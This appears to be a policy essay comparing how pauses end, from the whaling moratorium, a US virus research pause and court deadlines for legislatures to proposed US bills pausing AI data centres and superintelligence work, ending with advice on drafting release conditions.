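### The whaling moratorium and its 1990 review

The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments that sets catch limits, voted in 1982 to set every commercial limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions, just above the three-quarters majority needed to change catch limits. Whalers had driven several species close to extinction, and scientists were too uncertain about how many whales remained to agree on safe catches.

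The moratorium text required the Commission, by 1990 at the latest, to assess the effect on whale stocks and "consider modification" of the zero limits. Some governments had voted for the moratorium to give science time to catch up. But a duty to consider a change is much weaker than a backstop date, because the limits stayed at zero if members could not agree.

The scientists did most of what the Commission had asked. They assessed the main stocks, found that some, such as minke whales in the North Atlantic, were large enough to hunt, and designed a cautious formula for calculating catches. In 1993 the Commission declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, the British biologist who chaired the scientific committee, resigned, asking why the Commission had a committee if it treated the committee's unanimous advice with such contempt. The next year the Commission accepted the formula in principle,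 but decided not to use it until members also agreed on inspectors and other controls. Talks on those controls broke down in 2006.

By then Australia, Britain and many other members had come to oppose commercial whaling as cruel or simply wrong, however many whales there were, so no stock assessment could meet their objection. Demands had grown in a similar way during Europe's GM freeze, but no official has the power over whaling that the European Commission had over GM approvals.

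The three-quarters rule protected the zero catch limits once they were in force. In 2006 supporters of whaling passed a non-binding declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but the limits stayed in place. A compromise that would have allowed small catches under strict monitoring failed in 2010. In 2018 Japan proposed bringing back commercial limits for abundant stocks, but the proposal won only 27 of the 68 votes cast and needed 51.

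The countries that most wanted to hunt found ways around the moratorium. A member of the International Whaling Commission that formally objects to a new limit within a set period is not bound by it, and Norway has hunted minke whales commercially under its objection since 1993. Iceland left and rejoined with a reservation. Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s under American pressure, kept killing whales under an exception for scientific research, and left the Commission in 2019 to hunt in its own waters. Each of these workarounds reduced the demand for a deal, and the moratorium has survived partly because it does not bind the countries it would hurt most.

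For conservationists the whaling pause is a success, since commercial catches are a small fraction of what they were and several species have recovered. The pause is formally temporary, but ending it takes three-quarters of the votes, which suits advocates of a permanent ban very well.

### A research pause that one government could end

When the U.S. government paused some virus research, it set a condition for ending the pause that it could meet by itself. In 2014 federal laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff at one lab may have been exposed to live anthrax, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The accidents intensified an existing debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic.

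On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in mammals. It also asked scientists to pause existing work voluntarily. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, told about 20 projects to stop, then let some resume, including work on MERS that had a clear public health purpose.

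An advisory board on biosecurity then discussed the risks, and NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for a long study of the risks and benefits. The board made its recommendations in May 2016. In January 2017, days before President Obama left office, the White House told agencies what a review system had to include and said that an agency could lift the pause once it had such a system. The health department published its review framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, three years and two months after it began.

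No legislature had to vote. The officials who had stopped the funding also wrote the replacement policy. They wanted the research to continue in some form, and the condition they had set for ending the pause was a document they could produce. The affected scientists were a small group, but they had good access to NIH, which had its own reasons to restart the grants. The work continued after the presidency changed parties, although the change may have slowed it.

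The argument over the research continued after the pause ended. Under the 2017 framework, a panel in the health department reviewed a project only if NIH referred it, and NIH referred only a handful in the first few years. In 2023 the biosecurity board recommended a much broader definition of the research that needed review. The government published a wider policy in 2024, due to take effect in May 2025.

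President Trump replaced that plan on 5 May 2025 with another pause. His executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the White House science office wrote a new policy, which was due in 120 days. The office missed that September deadline. The executive branch again controlled both the pause and the condition for ending it. This time it had set itself a deadline, but no one in the White House faced consequences when it was missed.

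## Court deadlines for legislatures

Constitutional courts sometimes set deadlines for parliaments. Unlike the White House's deadline for a virus research policy, these often come with a stated consequence if parliament fails to act.

A court that finds a law unconstitutional can usually end it at once, but it may instead keep the law in force for a year or two while legislators write a replacement. Lawyers in Canada and South Africa call this a suspended declaration of invalidity. The research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, gives two reasons why German judges do something similar. Ending a law immediately might be dangerous, as the judges thought in a case about a counter-terrorism database. Legislators may also have several acceptable ways to fix the fault, and the judges would rather leave the choice to them.

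### Four rulings and their defaults

| Ruling | Deadline | Default if parliament did nothing | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, same-sex marriage, 24 May 2017 | 24 May 2019 | Same-sex couples could register marriages under the existing rules | Passed 17 May 2019, in force 24 May |
| South Africa, same-sex marriage, 1 December 2005 | 1 December 2006 | The Marriage Act would include the words "or spouse" | In force 30 November 2006 |
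| Canada, assisted dying, 6 February 2015 | 6 February 2016, later 6 June 2016 | The ban would no longer cover the patients the court had described | 17 June 2016 |
| South Korea, abortion, 11 April 2019 | 31 December 2020 | The criminal penalties would lapse | None by October 2026 |

The Taiwan Constitutional Court's *Taiwan Constitutional Interpretation NO.748* (2017) let legislators choose how to give same-sex couples equal protection. If they did not act within two years, a couple could marry under the Civil Code by taking a document signed by two witnesses to a registration office.

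In November 2018 Taiwan's voters backed two referendum proposals from opponents of same-sex marriage. About 72% wanted the Civil Code to limit marriage to a man and a woman, and 61% wanted to protect same-sex couples in some other way. The Judicial Yuan, which oversees the courts, said no law arising from the vote could contradict the ruling, according to Focus Taiwan's *Laws cannot contradict constitutional interpretation* (2018). Legislators who sympathised with the voters could not help them by doing nothing, because if no new law passed, same-sex couples would be able to marry under the Civil Code.

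The government wrote a separate act instead of amending the Civil Code. It let couples register marriages and inherit from each other, but a spouse could adopt only the other's biological child. For several years, officials also refused to register most marriages to people whose own countries did not allow same-sex marriage. The act passed a week before the deadline and gave couples somewhat less than the default would have.

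South Africa's fallback was even simpler. If Parliament did not act within a year, the Marriage Act would include the words "or spouse", as Mail & Guardian's *Parliament ordered to allow gay marriage* (2005) reported. One judge, Kate O'Regan, would have added the words immediately. The majority in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Minister of Home Affairs and Another v Fourie and Another* (2005) wanted Parliament to choose the remedy, but warned it against giving same-sex couples a separate and inferior status.

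The government's first bill offered same-sex couples only a "civil partnership". After public hearings, Parliament let any couple choose between a marriage and a civil partnership. The new act took effect one day before the deadline. It kept the older Marriage Act for opposite-sex couples and allowed state marriage officers to refuse same-sex weddings on grounds of conscience. Parliament removed that right in 2020.

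In *Carter v. Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban on assisted dying for competent adults who clearly consented and had a serious, incurable condition that caused them intolerable suffering. It gave Parliament 12 months to respond. Ettel notes in *Remedial Postscripts* that a federal election that October used up much of the time. The new government asked for six more months, and the Court granted four. It also ruled, 5 to 4, that during the extension patients could ask a judge for permission to die with a doctor's help.

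Parliament missed the second date by 11 days, partly because the Senate and the House of Commons disagreed about who should qualify. For those 11 days the ban no longer applied to the patients in the ruling, and doctors relied on guidance from their professional regulators. The new law required safeguards such as two independent medical opinions. It also required that a patient's natural death be "reasonably foreseeable", so it covered fewer patients than the ruling did.

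### South Korea's missed deadline

South Korea's Constitutional Court ordered the National Assembly to rewrite the abortion ban by the end of 2020. Lee's *90 Days Left for Alternative Abortion Legislation* reports that 90 days before the deadline, the Assembly had no bill and women's groups were demanding complete repeal. The government soon proposed allowing abortion on request up to 14 weeks, and up to 24 weeks in some circumstances, but the Assembly never passed the proposal. Kim's *Abortion care in post-decriminalization South Korea* explains that the penalties lapsed on 1 January 2021, decriminalizing abortion for the first time since 1953.

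The default had taken effect as planned. But it gave women's groups most of what they wanted, and the government's bill would have made later abortions criminal again. Religious conservatives disliked the default far more, but many could not support a bill that allowed abortion up to 14 weeks either. The governing party could only lose votes by raising the subject. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that later bills died when the Assembly's term ended.

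Removing the penalties did not settle how doctors should provide abortions. *Abortion legislation returns to spotlight after 7-year limbo* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the drug safety agency called the lack of a clear law its biggest obstacle to approving abortion pills. In March 2026 a court convicted defendants of murder over an abortion late in pregnancy, because a foetus counts as a person once delivery begins. The judges said they had considered the Assembly's failure to legislate, The Korea Times (2026) reported. After an appeal ruling in July, campaigners again called for a law, according to JURIST's *South Korea urged to extend protections for women after appeal decision* (2026).

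The government has since decided to proceed without a new law. In September 2026 it announced that it aimed to allow abortion pills for women up to nine weeks pregnant by the first quarter of 2027, according to Associated Press' *South Korea set to approve abortion pills for the 1st time* (2026). The main association of obstetricians still wants legislation, including protection from prosecution. *South Korea to legalize abortion pills despite unresolved gaps in the law* (Kim, 2026) lists consent, dispensing by pharmacies and liability among the open questions. Several bills are pending, but legal access to the pills will weaken one of the strongest arguments for passing any of them.

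### Whether a specific default made the difference

Taiwan and South Africa had the most specific defaults, and both met their deadlines, which fits the idea that a clear, self-executing rule helps. But South Korea's default was also self-executing, and its legislature missed the deadline. The more important difference is probably who disliked the default. Taiwan's government wanted to keep its promise to leave the Civil Code alone, South Africa's wanted to avoid changing the Marriage Act, and Canada's wanted safeguards and narrower access. Each needed to pass a law to get what it wanted. South Korea's governing party could accept the default more easily than a vote.

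Four cases cannot rule out every other explanation. A government majority makes a law easier to pass, but all four governments had one when their deadlines arrived. South Korea's governing party and its satellite had won 180 of the Assembly's 300 seats in April 2020.

Public opinion explains even less. The parliaments of Taiwan and South Africa legislated even though Taiwan's voters had just rejected same-sex marriage and 78% of South Africans in a 2003 survey said that sex between people of the same sex was always wrong. In South Korea, a Realmeter poll in the week of the ruling found 58% in favour of abolishing the abortion ban.

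A more serious rival explanation is that abortion is hard to legislate on. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the country's abortion law in 1988 with immediate effect. A replacement passed the House of Commons but failed in the Senate on a tied vote in 1991, and Canada has had no criminal law on abortion since. As in South Korea, both opponents of abortion and defenders of the new freedom disliked the compromise.

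But legislators can agree on abortion when the default is different. In 1993 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a new abortion law and issued detailed temporary rules, which let women end a pregnancy in the first 12 weeks without punishment if they had counselling. Parliament passed a law in 1995 that largely followed those rules. The judges had effectively written a compromise, and legislators who disliked it had little chance of getting a very different law past the same court.

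### How often parliaments meet the deadlines

South Korea publishes the clearest totals. From 1988 to March 2026, its Constitutional Court ruled against 619 statutory provisions, and the Assembly amended 593 of them, or 95.8%, according to Asia Economy's *Expansion of Voting Rights for Overseas Koreans*. That rate counts late amendments, so it doesn't show how often the Assembly met its deadlines. Asia Economy's *15 Laws Unchanged Despite Unconstitutionality Rulings, 9 Have Missed Deadlines* reports that nine of the 15 laws awaiting amendment in June 2025 were overdue.

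One overdue law shows that a severe default can have no practical effect for years. In 2014 the court ruled that the National Referendum Act wrongly excluded some Koreans living abroad. After the deadline passed, the country had no valid rules for drawing up the voter list, so officials could not have held a referendum. The Assembly finally amended the act in March 2026, while leading politicians were proposing a referendum on changing the constitution.

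Canadian legislatures complied with 28 of 30 Supreme Court rulings under the Charter of Rights between 2010 and 2023. This count is based on what the new laws contained, not when they passed. The two exceptions were Parliament's responses on sex work and assisted dying, even though the sex work law met its deadline. The count also depends on how compliance is defined, and *Redefining Legislative Compliance* proposes a scale that includes partial compliance. *Suspended Declarations of Invalidity in Canada* (Anayo-Enechukwu, 2025) found that suspended rulings do prompt legislatures to respond, but it studied legal doctrine and did not measure how quickly they did so.

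A comparable count for Germany is hard to find, but two tax rulings are useful to compare. In December 2014 the Constitutional Court found that inheritance tax was too generous to people who inherited businesses. It told Parliament to fix the law by 30 June 2016 but let the old rules continue until then, and they stayed in use after the deadline passed, so the heirs who benefited had no reason to press for a new law. Parliament finished the reform in October 2016, after the court had announced that it would take up the matter again.

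In April 2018 the same court ruled against the property tax, which relied on land values from 1964 in the west and 1935 in the east. This time, local governments would lose the right to collect the tax, worth about €14 billion a year, if no new law was in force by the end of 2019. Parliament passed the reform in November 2019, even though it needed a constitutional amendment and therefore two-thirds majorities. The same parties were in government for both deadlines. Property tax may have been an easier subject, since every level of government wanted the money, but the comparison supports choosing a default that hurts the people who can pass the law.

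The timing of the consequence also matters. In 2008 Germany's constitutional court gave Parliament until June 2011 to correct the rules for distributing seats in federal elections. Without a correction, the country could not have held a valid election, but none was due until 2013, and the new law took effect about five months late.

Some rulings have no default. Hungary's Constitutional Court can find that Parliament has wrongly failed to legislate and set a date for it to act, but it cannot write the missing law. At the end of June 2026, the court's list of these failures, *Jogalkotói mulasztások* (2026), still included a 2013 ruling about people who had lost rights over state-owned forests without proper safeguards.

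### Costs of a court deadline

Court deadlines can also produce laws that governments are not ready to carry out. In 2019 a Quebec judge struck down the requirement in Canada's assisted dying law that a patient's death be "reasonably foreseeable" and gave Parliament six months to respond. The courts extended that deadline four times, until March 2021, when Parliament removed the requirement. The same act opened assisted dying to people whose only condition was a mental illness, after a two-year wait, partly because of the approaching deadline and a wish to avoid another lawsuit. Parliament postponed that change in 2023 and again in 2024, to March 2027, mainly because the provinces and others who would have to provide the service said they were not ready.

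Lawyers also disagree about whether judges should use the device. Some critics think it defers too much to parliament and others think it draws judges into politics, while supporters see it as a way for courts and legislatures to cooperate (Serafin 2022). Whichever view is right, people whose rights the old law violates have to wait.

### Defaults that allow and defaults that forbid

In all four rulings, a restriction ended on a set date if the legislature did nothing, so people who wanted to keep some limits had to get a law passed. Under the data centre moratorium, opponents would have to get a law passed instead. A moratorium modelled on the Taiwan ruling would let construction resume on a fixed date under rules already written into the clause. Supporters who wanted stricter rules would have a reason to bargain before that date.

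The threat also came from outside the legislature, so Taiwan's legislators could not cancel the ruling by an ordinary vote, whereas Congress can postpone any date it sets for itself. Canada is a partial exception because its constitution lets the federal Parliament override many Charter rights for five years at a time, though it has never done so.

King (2023), in *Wind-Down Authority Across the St. Lawrence*, urges caution in comparing Canada with the United States. A Canadian prime minister with a majority can usually get a bill through Parliament, while an American president often faces a Congress controlled by the other party.

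The U.S. Supreme Court has occasionally delayed the effect of a ruling so that Congress could respond, with poor results. In June 1982 it found that Congress had given bankruptcy judges too much power. It gave Congress until October to fix the problem, then until 24 December. Congress missed both dates, and federal courts continued to handle bankruptcy cases under their own emergency rule until a new law passed in July 1984.

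The Federal Election Commission could not improvise in the same way. In January 1976 the Court ruled that Congress had appointed some of the commission's members unconstitutionally. The Court briefly extended its deadline, but the commission lost most of its powers on 22 March. It could no longer approve public money for presidential candidates, who were in the middle of their primaries. Congress passed a new law, which President Ford signed on 11 May, seven weeks after the deadline.

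## Current proposals to pause AI until rules exist

Two bills in Congress would halt AI work until rules for it exist. The data centre moratorium would last until Congress passed a law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI until a new government department had issued rules, without Congress having to vote on AI again. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the second bill on 23 September 2026.

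Neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January. In a Senate speech at the start of December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

### A pause that waits for a new department

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence. In their summary of the act, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

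The act would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). That is roughly the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and most leading models are now larger. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a much harsher penalty than any in the data centre bill.

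The permanent ban could cover some of the systems that the pause is supposed to release. Current models already match skilled people at many kinds of work, so a regulator might decide that some of them count as superintelligence under the sponsors' summary. Stan describes a narrower test that requires a system to beat people in most domains. The wording matters because new safety rules would end the pause but not the ban.

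Ending the pause would take several steps, and each could stall. Congress would have to fund the department, since a law that creates an agency does not usually fund it. The president would have to nominate a secretary, and the Senate would vote on the nominee. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, 44 Republican senators refused to confirm any director unless Congress first weakened the agency. The Senate did not confirm one until July 2013.

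The department would then have to hire people. Sanders and Casar write in their summary that it must be "up and running", while Stan describes it as "fully staffed". Large agencies always have vacancies, so "fully staffed" could be impossible to meet if a court read it literally. The summary does not name anyone who would decide that the department was ready.

The department would then have to write the rules, and the summary gives it no deadline. Agencies that do have a statutory deadline still finish more than a year late on average, Gersen and O'Connell found. Companies could challenge the rules in court as too strict, or campaigners as too weak. If a judge struck the rules down, it is unclear whether the pause would return. Even with valid rules in place, the department could prolong the pause by granting no charters.

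The president would control most of these steps, so the length of the pause would depend on who held the office. Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Forkast, his administration co-hosted the meeting in early September at which the G20 countries endorsed principles advising against new AI-specific regulators. If Congress somehow overrode his veto, he would do better to staff the department quickly and have it issue weak rules than to refuse to set it up, which would prolong a pause he dislikes. A later president who wanted a lasting halt could leave the department's top jobs empty.

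This condition is still easier to meet than the one in the data centre bill. Companies wanting to resume training would have a strong reason to lobby for the department's budget and its nominees, and a single secretary could sign the rules. The 2014 pause on virus research ended in much the same way, after the officials who imposed it wrote a replacement policy. That pause lasted more than three years, even though the agency already existed and officials wanted the research to continue.

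### Whether the data centre bill's conditions can be met

The data centre bill sets seven main conditions that laws must meet to end the moratorium. Some are ordinary legislative aims, but others are outcomes that no law can guarantee.

| What the later laws must ensure | Could a law do it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release | Yes, as with new drugs | Trump and many Republicans oppose it |
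| No job losses to AI, and shared wealth | Only in part | Congress can tax and spend, but it cannot guarantee jobs |
| No increase in electricity bills | Mostly, by charging data centres for power and grid upgrades | Prices also rise for other reasons |
| No harm to the environment or climate | Not if read literally | Every large site uses land and power |
| No government subsidies | Yes | Many states offer them |
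| Union jobs | Yes | Most Republicans would object |
| Local power to reject a project | Yes | Many communities would use it |

Parts of the list have already appeared in other bills. In June, Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a sovereign wealth fund (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The Senate has voted to advance a measure on electricity costs. The ban on subsidies would affect state budgets as well as federal ones. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost $3.3 billion.

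A later law could lift the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, so how long the halt lasts depends in practice on whether the people who could block such a law would prefer to keep the moratorium.

Sanders and some of his House allies would probably keep the construction pause if the only alternative were a weak law on electricity bills and voluntary testing, but they are far short of the 41 senators needed to block such a law. If the senators who take office in January were ranked from those who want the strictest rules to those who want the weakest, the 41st would probably be a mainstream Democrat who would accept moderate rules in exchange for letting construction resume.

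However, a Senate that had passed the moratorium would be very different from today's. While Trump is president, the bill would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so at least 67 senators would have voted for a halt, and many of them might refuse a moderate replacement. If a president who supported the bill signed it after 2029, it would still normally need 60 senators, and its supporters would again have more than enough votes to block a repeal.

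Public opinion could make senators less willing to compromise. Giella cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. A senator who privately liked a deal might decide that voting to restart construction was not worth the trouble.

The direct costs would fall on developers, their lenders, building workers, equipment makers, and towns that had counted on the tax revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, has stressed the effects on jobs and tax revenue. But owners of existing data centres could charge more as computing power became scarce. Some of the largest technology companies own many of those sites, so they might tolerate a halt more easily than smaller rivals that had not yet built. This would weaken the pressure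 for a law, because the companies with the most lobbyists would not be hurt the most.

### Buying time and moving abroad

Supporters of the data centre bill argue that a halt would give Congress time to write strong federal safeguards. Sanders fears that Congress is "totally unprepared" for the changes AI will bring, Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. A halt could slow the industry's growth, but companies would keep using their existing data centres, and better chips and software would let them do more with each. The superintelligence bill would give Congress time more directly because it would stop the training of large models anywhere in the country.

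Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed that bill in a statement saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", Cappelletti reported. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach, Roll Call reported.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, objects that a pause would give up the benefits of more capable AI, which he argued in a 2026 ITIF statement could speed up medical research and lower prices for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause every AI system, and that he also expects medical breakthroughs. They disagree partly about whether smaller models can deliver those benefits, which nobody can settle in advance.

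The other main objection is that China would continue developing AI. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements banning superintelligence, but the pause would begin before any country had signed one.

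If American companies had to stop while Chinese rivals caught up, they would lose more each month and have more reason to accept strict rules. If they could move their work abroad, they would lose less and could hold out longer in the bargaining. The data centre bill's export ban would make it hard to equip replacement sites overseas with American chips, but it would not affect data centres already operating abroad or chips made by Chinese companies.

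The export ban would also hurt many more groups. Chipmakers would lose foreign as well as American sales and would probably lobby hard for a deal, as might foreign governments. Other countries could instead switch suppliers, and American companies might never win those customers back after the ban ended.

### Suspending state AI laws instead

A pause can also apply to regulation. In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, arguing that companies needed one national standard instead of 50 sets of rules. The House approved a ten-year suspension on 22 May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, according to *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*. CBN's *'AI Is a Different Beast. It's Not Human'* reported that a bipartisan group of 260 state lawmakers urged Congress to remove the suspension.

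Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the provision so that states would risk losing some federal broadband money if they enforced AI laws. A later compromise to shorten the suspension to five years failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Supporters kept trying to suspend state AI laws. In September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which paired a federal plan for AI with a temporary suspension of certain state laws. An attempt to add a suspension to the annual defence bill failed late that year. In December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other officials to look for ways to withhold federal money. It also called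 for a proposal for a national law. An executive order cannot suspend state laws by itself, and states have continued to regulate AI. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to Cappelletti.

Whether suspending state AI laws would spur Congress to act depends on who wants a national law and why. Supporters of a suspension say it would give Congress room to write a single standard without competing with the states. But AI companies want a national standard largely because state laws differ. If Congress suspended those laws for ten years, the companies would have most of what they wanted and little reason to support federal rules. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, warned in the New York Times in June 2025 that the suspension could leave the country with neither state protections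 nor a national policy.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Cruz used as a model, supports that warning. It barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years while a commission studied the subject. The commission could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. However, many members wanted internet access to remain untaxed for its own sake, so the law's history does not show that a suspension would always become permanent.

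State laws do not guarantee federal action either. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, and technology companies soon asked Congress for a national one, but seven years later Congress had still not passed one. Members disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether people could sue companies that broke it. A suspension of state laws might work better if it lasted only a year or two and the laws then returned automatically. Companies would have a reason to bargain before the suspension ended, and supporters of the state laws would get them back if Congress did not act.

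### Local pauses with end dates

Most data centre pauses now in force in the United States are local and have an end date. Counties and cities usually adopt them so they can write zoning rules. The board that imposes a local pause can also write the rules that replace it, often by a simple majority.

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to pause new data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The order applies to those that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). It lasts for up to a year while the state writes rules on data centres' environmental effects and demands on the grid (ABC7, *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Maine's legislature approved a statewide pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

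Many local pauses have outlasted their first end date. Lexington, Kentucky, voted 11 to 0 to extend its data center moratorium to October 2027 (LEX 18, *Lexington's data center moratorium extended through Oct. 2027*, 2026). Baltimore County added a year to its moratorium (Bansil, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*, 2026). On 1 December, the commissioners of Bulloch County, Georgia, voted 3 to 0 to extend theirs for another six months (Statesboro Herald, *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months*, 2026). These votes were easy to win, like Italy's repeated extensions of its facial recognition ban, so the end dates did little to make anyone finish the rules.

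Some of the delay seems to be ordinary drafting. WSB-TV's *DeKalb County extends data center moratorium another 100 days* (2026) reports that DeKalb County, also in Georgia, extended its pause by another 100 days so that residents and officials could review a final proposal. WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026) reports that Cherokee County more than doubled its pause while it still had no ordinance for data centres. These examples probably overstate the problem, because extensions attract more news coverage than rules finished on time.

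California law generally limits emergency zoning moratoria to two years in total. Mendocino County's supervisors have extended theirs, which covers data centers, to 2028 and exempted projects of up to 3 megawatts. Maureen Mulheren, the only supervisor to vote against the extension, objected that colleagues had worked out the threshold over lunch (Coryell 2026, *Mendocino County supervisors extend data center moratorium to 2028*).

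Voters have also adopted limits with no end date. In November, nine Ohio towns approved bans on data centres, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Four apply only to sites using more than 25 megawatts, and the other five cover all data centres. A developer can build in the next town instead, so these bans put little pressure on a state legislature.

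Texas may soon try something closer to the federal bill. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship in November, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions, Ruddock reported. The Texas legislature meets in January of odd-numbered years for at most 140 days. If Hinojosa imposed a pause in January, legislators would have a deadline at the end of May, after which they would not meet again until 2029 unless the governor called them back.

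### Scientific consensus or a fixed wait

The end of a pause can also depend on evidence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement signed by Hinton and Bengio that would ban superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Sanders's staff quote this test in *Section by Section*, but the permanent ban in his September bill has no such exit.

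Pollsters could measure public support, but someone would have to choose the question and the percentage needed. Scientific consensus is harder to establish because researchers disagree about what would count as proof of safety. Requiring broad consensus would also let a sizeable minority of experts keep the ban in place. Naming a scientific body to decide would help, but governments can ignore even unanimous scientific advice, as the whaling moratorium shows.

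Supporters of the test can reasonably answer that a technology that might kill everyone should stay banned until most experts believe it is safe. They are trying to prevent a disaster, and forcing a law quickly is at most a secondary aim. Unlike the pause in the superintelligence bill, the statement would also let companies continue to develop advanced AI below the banned level, so researchers could keep gathering evidence about safety.

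AI companies have promised to pause under a looser condition. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Each company would decide when to stop and when to start again. That makes deadlock unlikely, but a company under pressure from competitors could conclude that its safeguards were good enough.

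Amodei's November 2026 proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* relies mainly on a fixed waiting period. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause and would put this wait into a law that also required outside testing and let the government block risky training.

The wait could not become a deadlock, because it would end without a vote or an official finding. But it would not force Congress to act, since Congress would have to pass a law before the first wait began. Because 60 to 90 days is far too short for an agency to write new rules, the wait's value would depend on what testers could learn in that time and whether officials could extend it if testers found something dangerous. The law would also need a clear measure of when a model was "much stronger", or developers could avoid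 the wait by releasing a series of smaller improvements.

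## Drafting a pause that can end

The data centre moratorium could last for ever, while Amodei's fixed wait would end regardless of what Congress did. Drafters can aim for a pause between these two that gives Congress a strong reason to pass a law but ends or softens if it does not. This involves several choices, and most of the ones that make a pause easier to end also reduce the pressure on Congress to replace it with a law.

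### What to halt and who should pay

A halt that covers half-built sites, as the one in the moratorium bill would, leaves unfinished buildings standing and gives their owners the best grounds to demand compensation. Halting only new projects avoids this, but it delays the pressure on companies, which would rush to begin more sites before the law took effect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed some duties in the EU's AI Act, contains a similar exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk AI system before the duties start, it can keep selling more units without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. Companies therefore have a good reason to launch early. Drafters of a construction pause could limit this rush to start by exempting only projects that began before the sponsors introduced the bill. That would be hard on a developer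 who had ignored the bill because most bills never become law.

Supporters of a halt usually lose little by waiting. Drafters could change that by withholding something those supporters want, such as federal money for the electricity grid or for retraining workers, until a replacement law passes. That would also hurt towns and workers with no part in the dispute, and Congress could release the money early, as it did for air traffic controllers in 2013.

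### One act or a list of contents

The simplest release condition is a law that expressly ends the pause. Requiring that law to include specific contents, as the moratorium bill does, would not stop a later Congress from ending the pause in a single sentence.

The list might work better in the instructions to the committee that writes the replacement. The committee would have to report a bill with a section on each subject on the list. This would hurt the sponsors politically, because they could no longer tell voters that construction would stay stopped until workers had protection.

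A condition can also depend on measurable facts. In *Dynamic Legislation*, Kysar (2019) uses the title phrase for laws that adjust to outside events without another vote. During the 2017 tax debate, for example, lawmakers proposed shrinking the tax cuts automatically if the economy grew too slowly. Kysar prefers such laws to sunsets and automatic penalties, but warns that they are often difficult to design because drafters need so much information at the start. They are therefore better suited to subjects with reliable data.

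A clause could release each data centre from the pause once the grid operator certified that its developer had paid for the power lines and plants it needed. That would deal with electricity bills fairly well. Nobody has a comparable measure for job losses to AI, because economists would disagree about which losses AI had caused.

### Who can meet the condition

The more people who can end a pause, the less likely it is to get stuck. But the Constitution does not allow Congress to let one chamber or a committee lift a pause without passing a full law.

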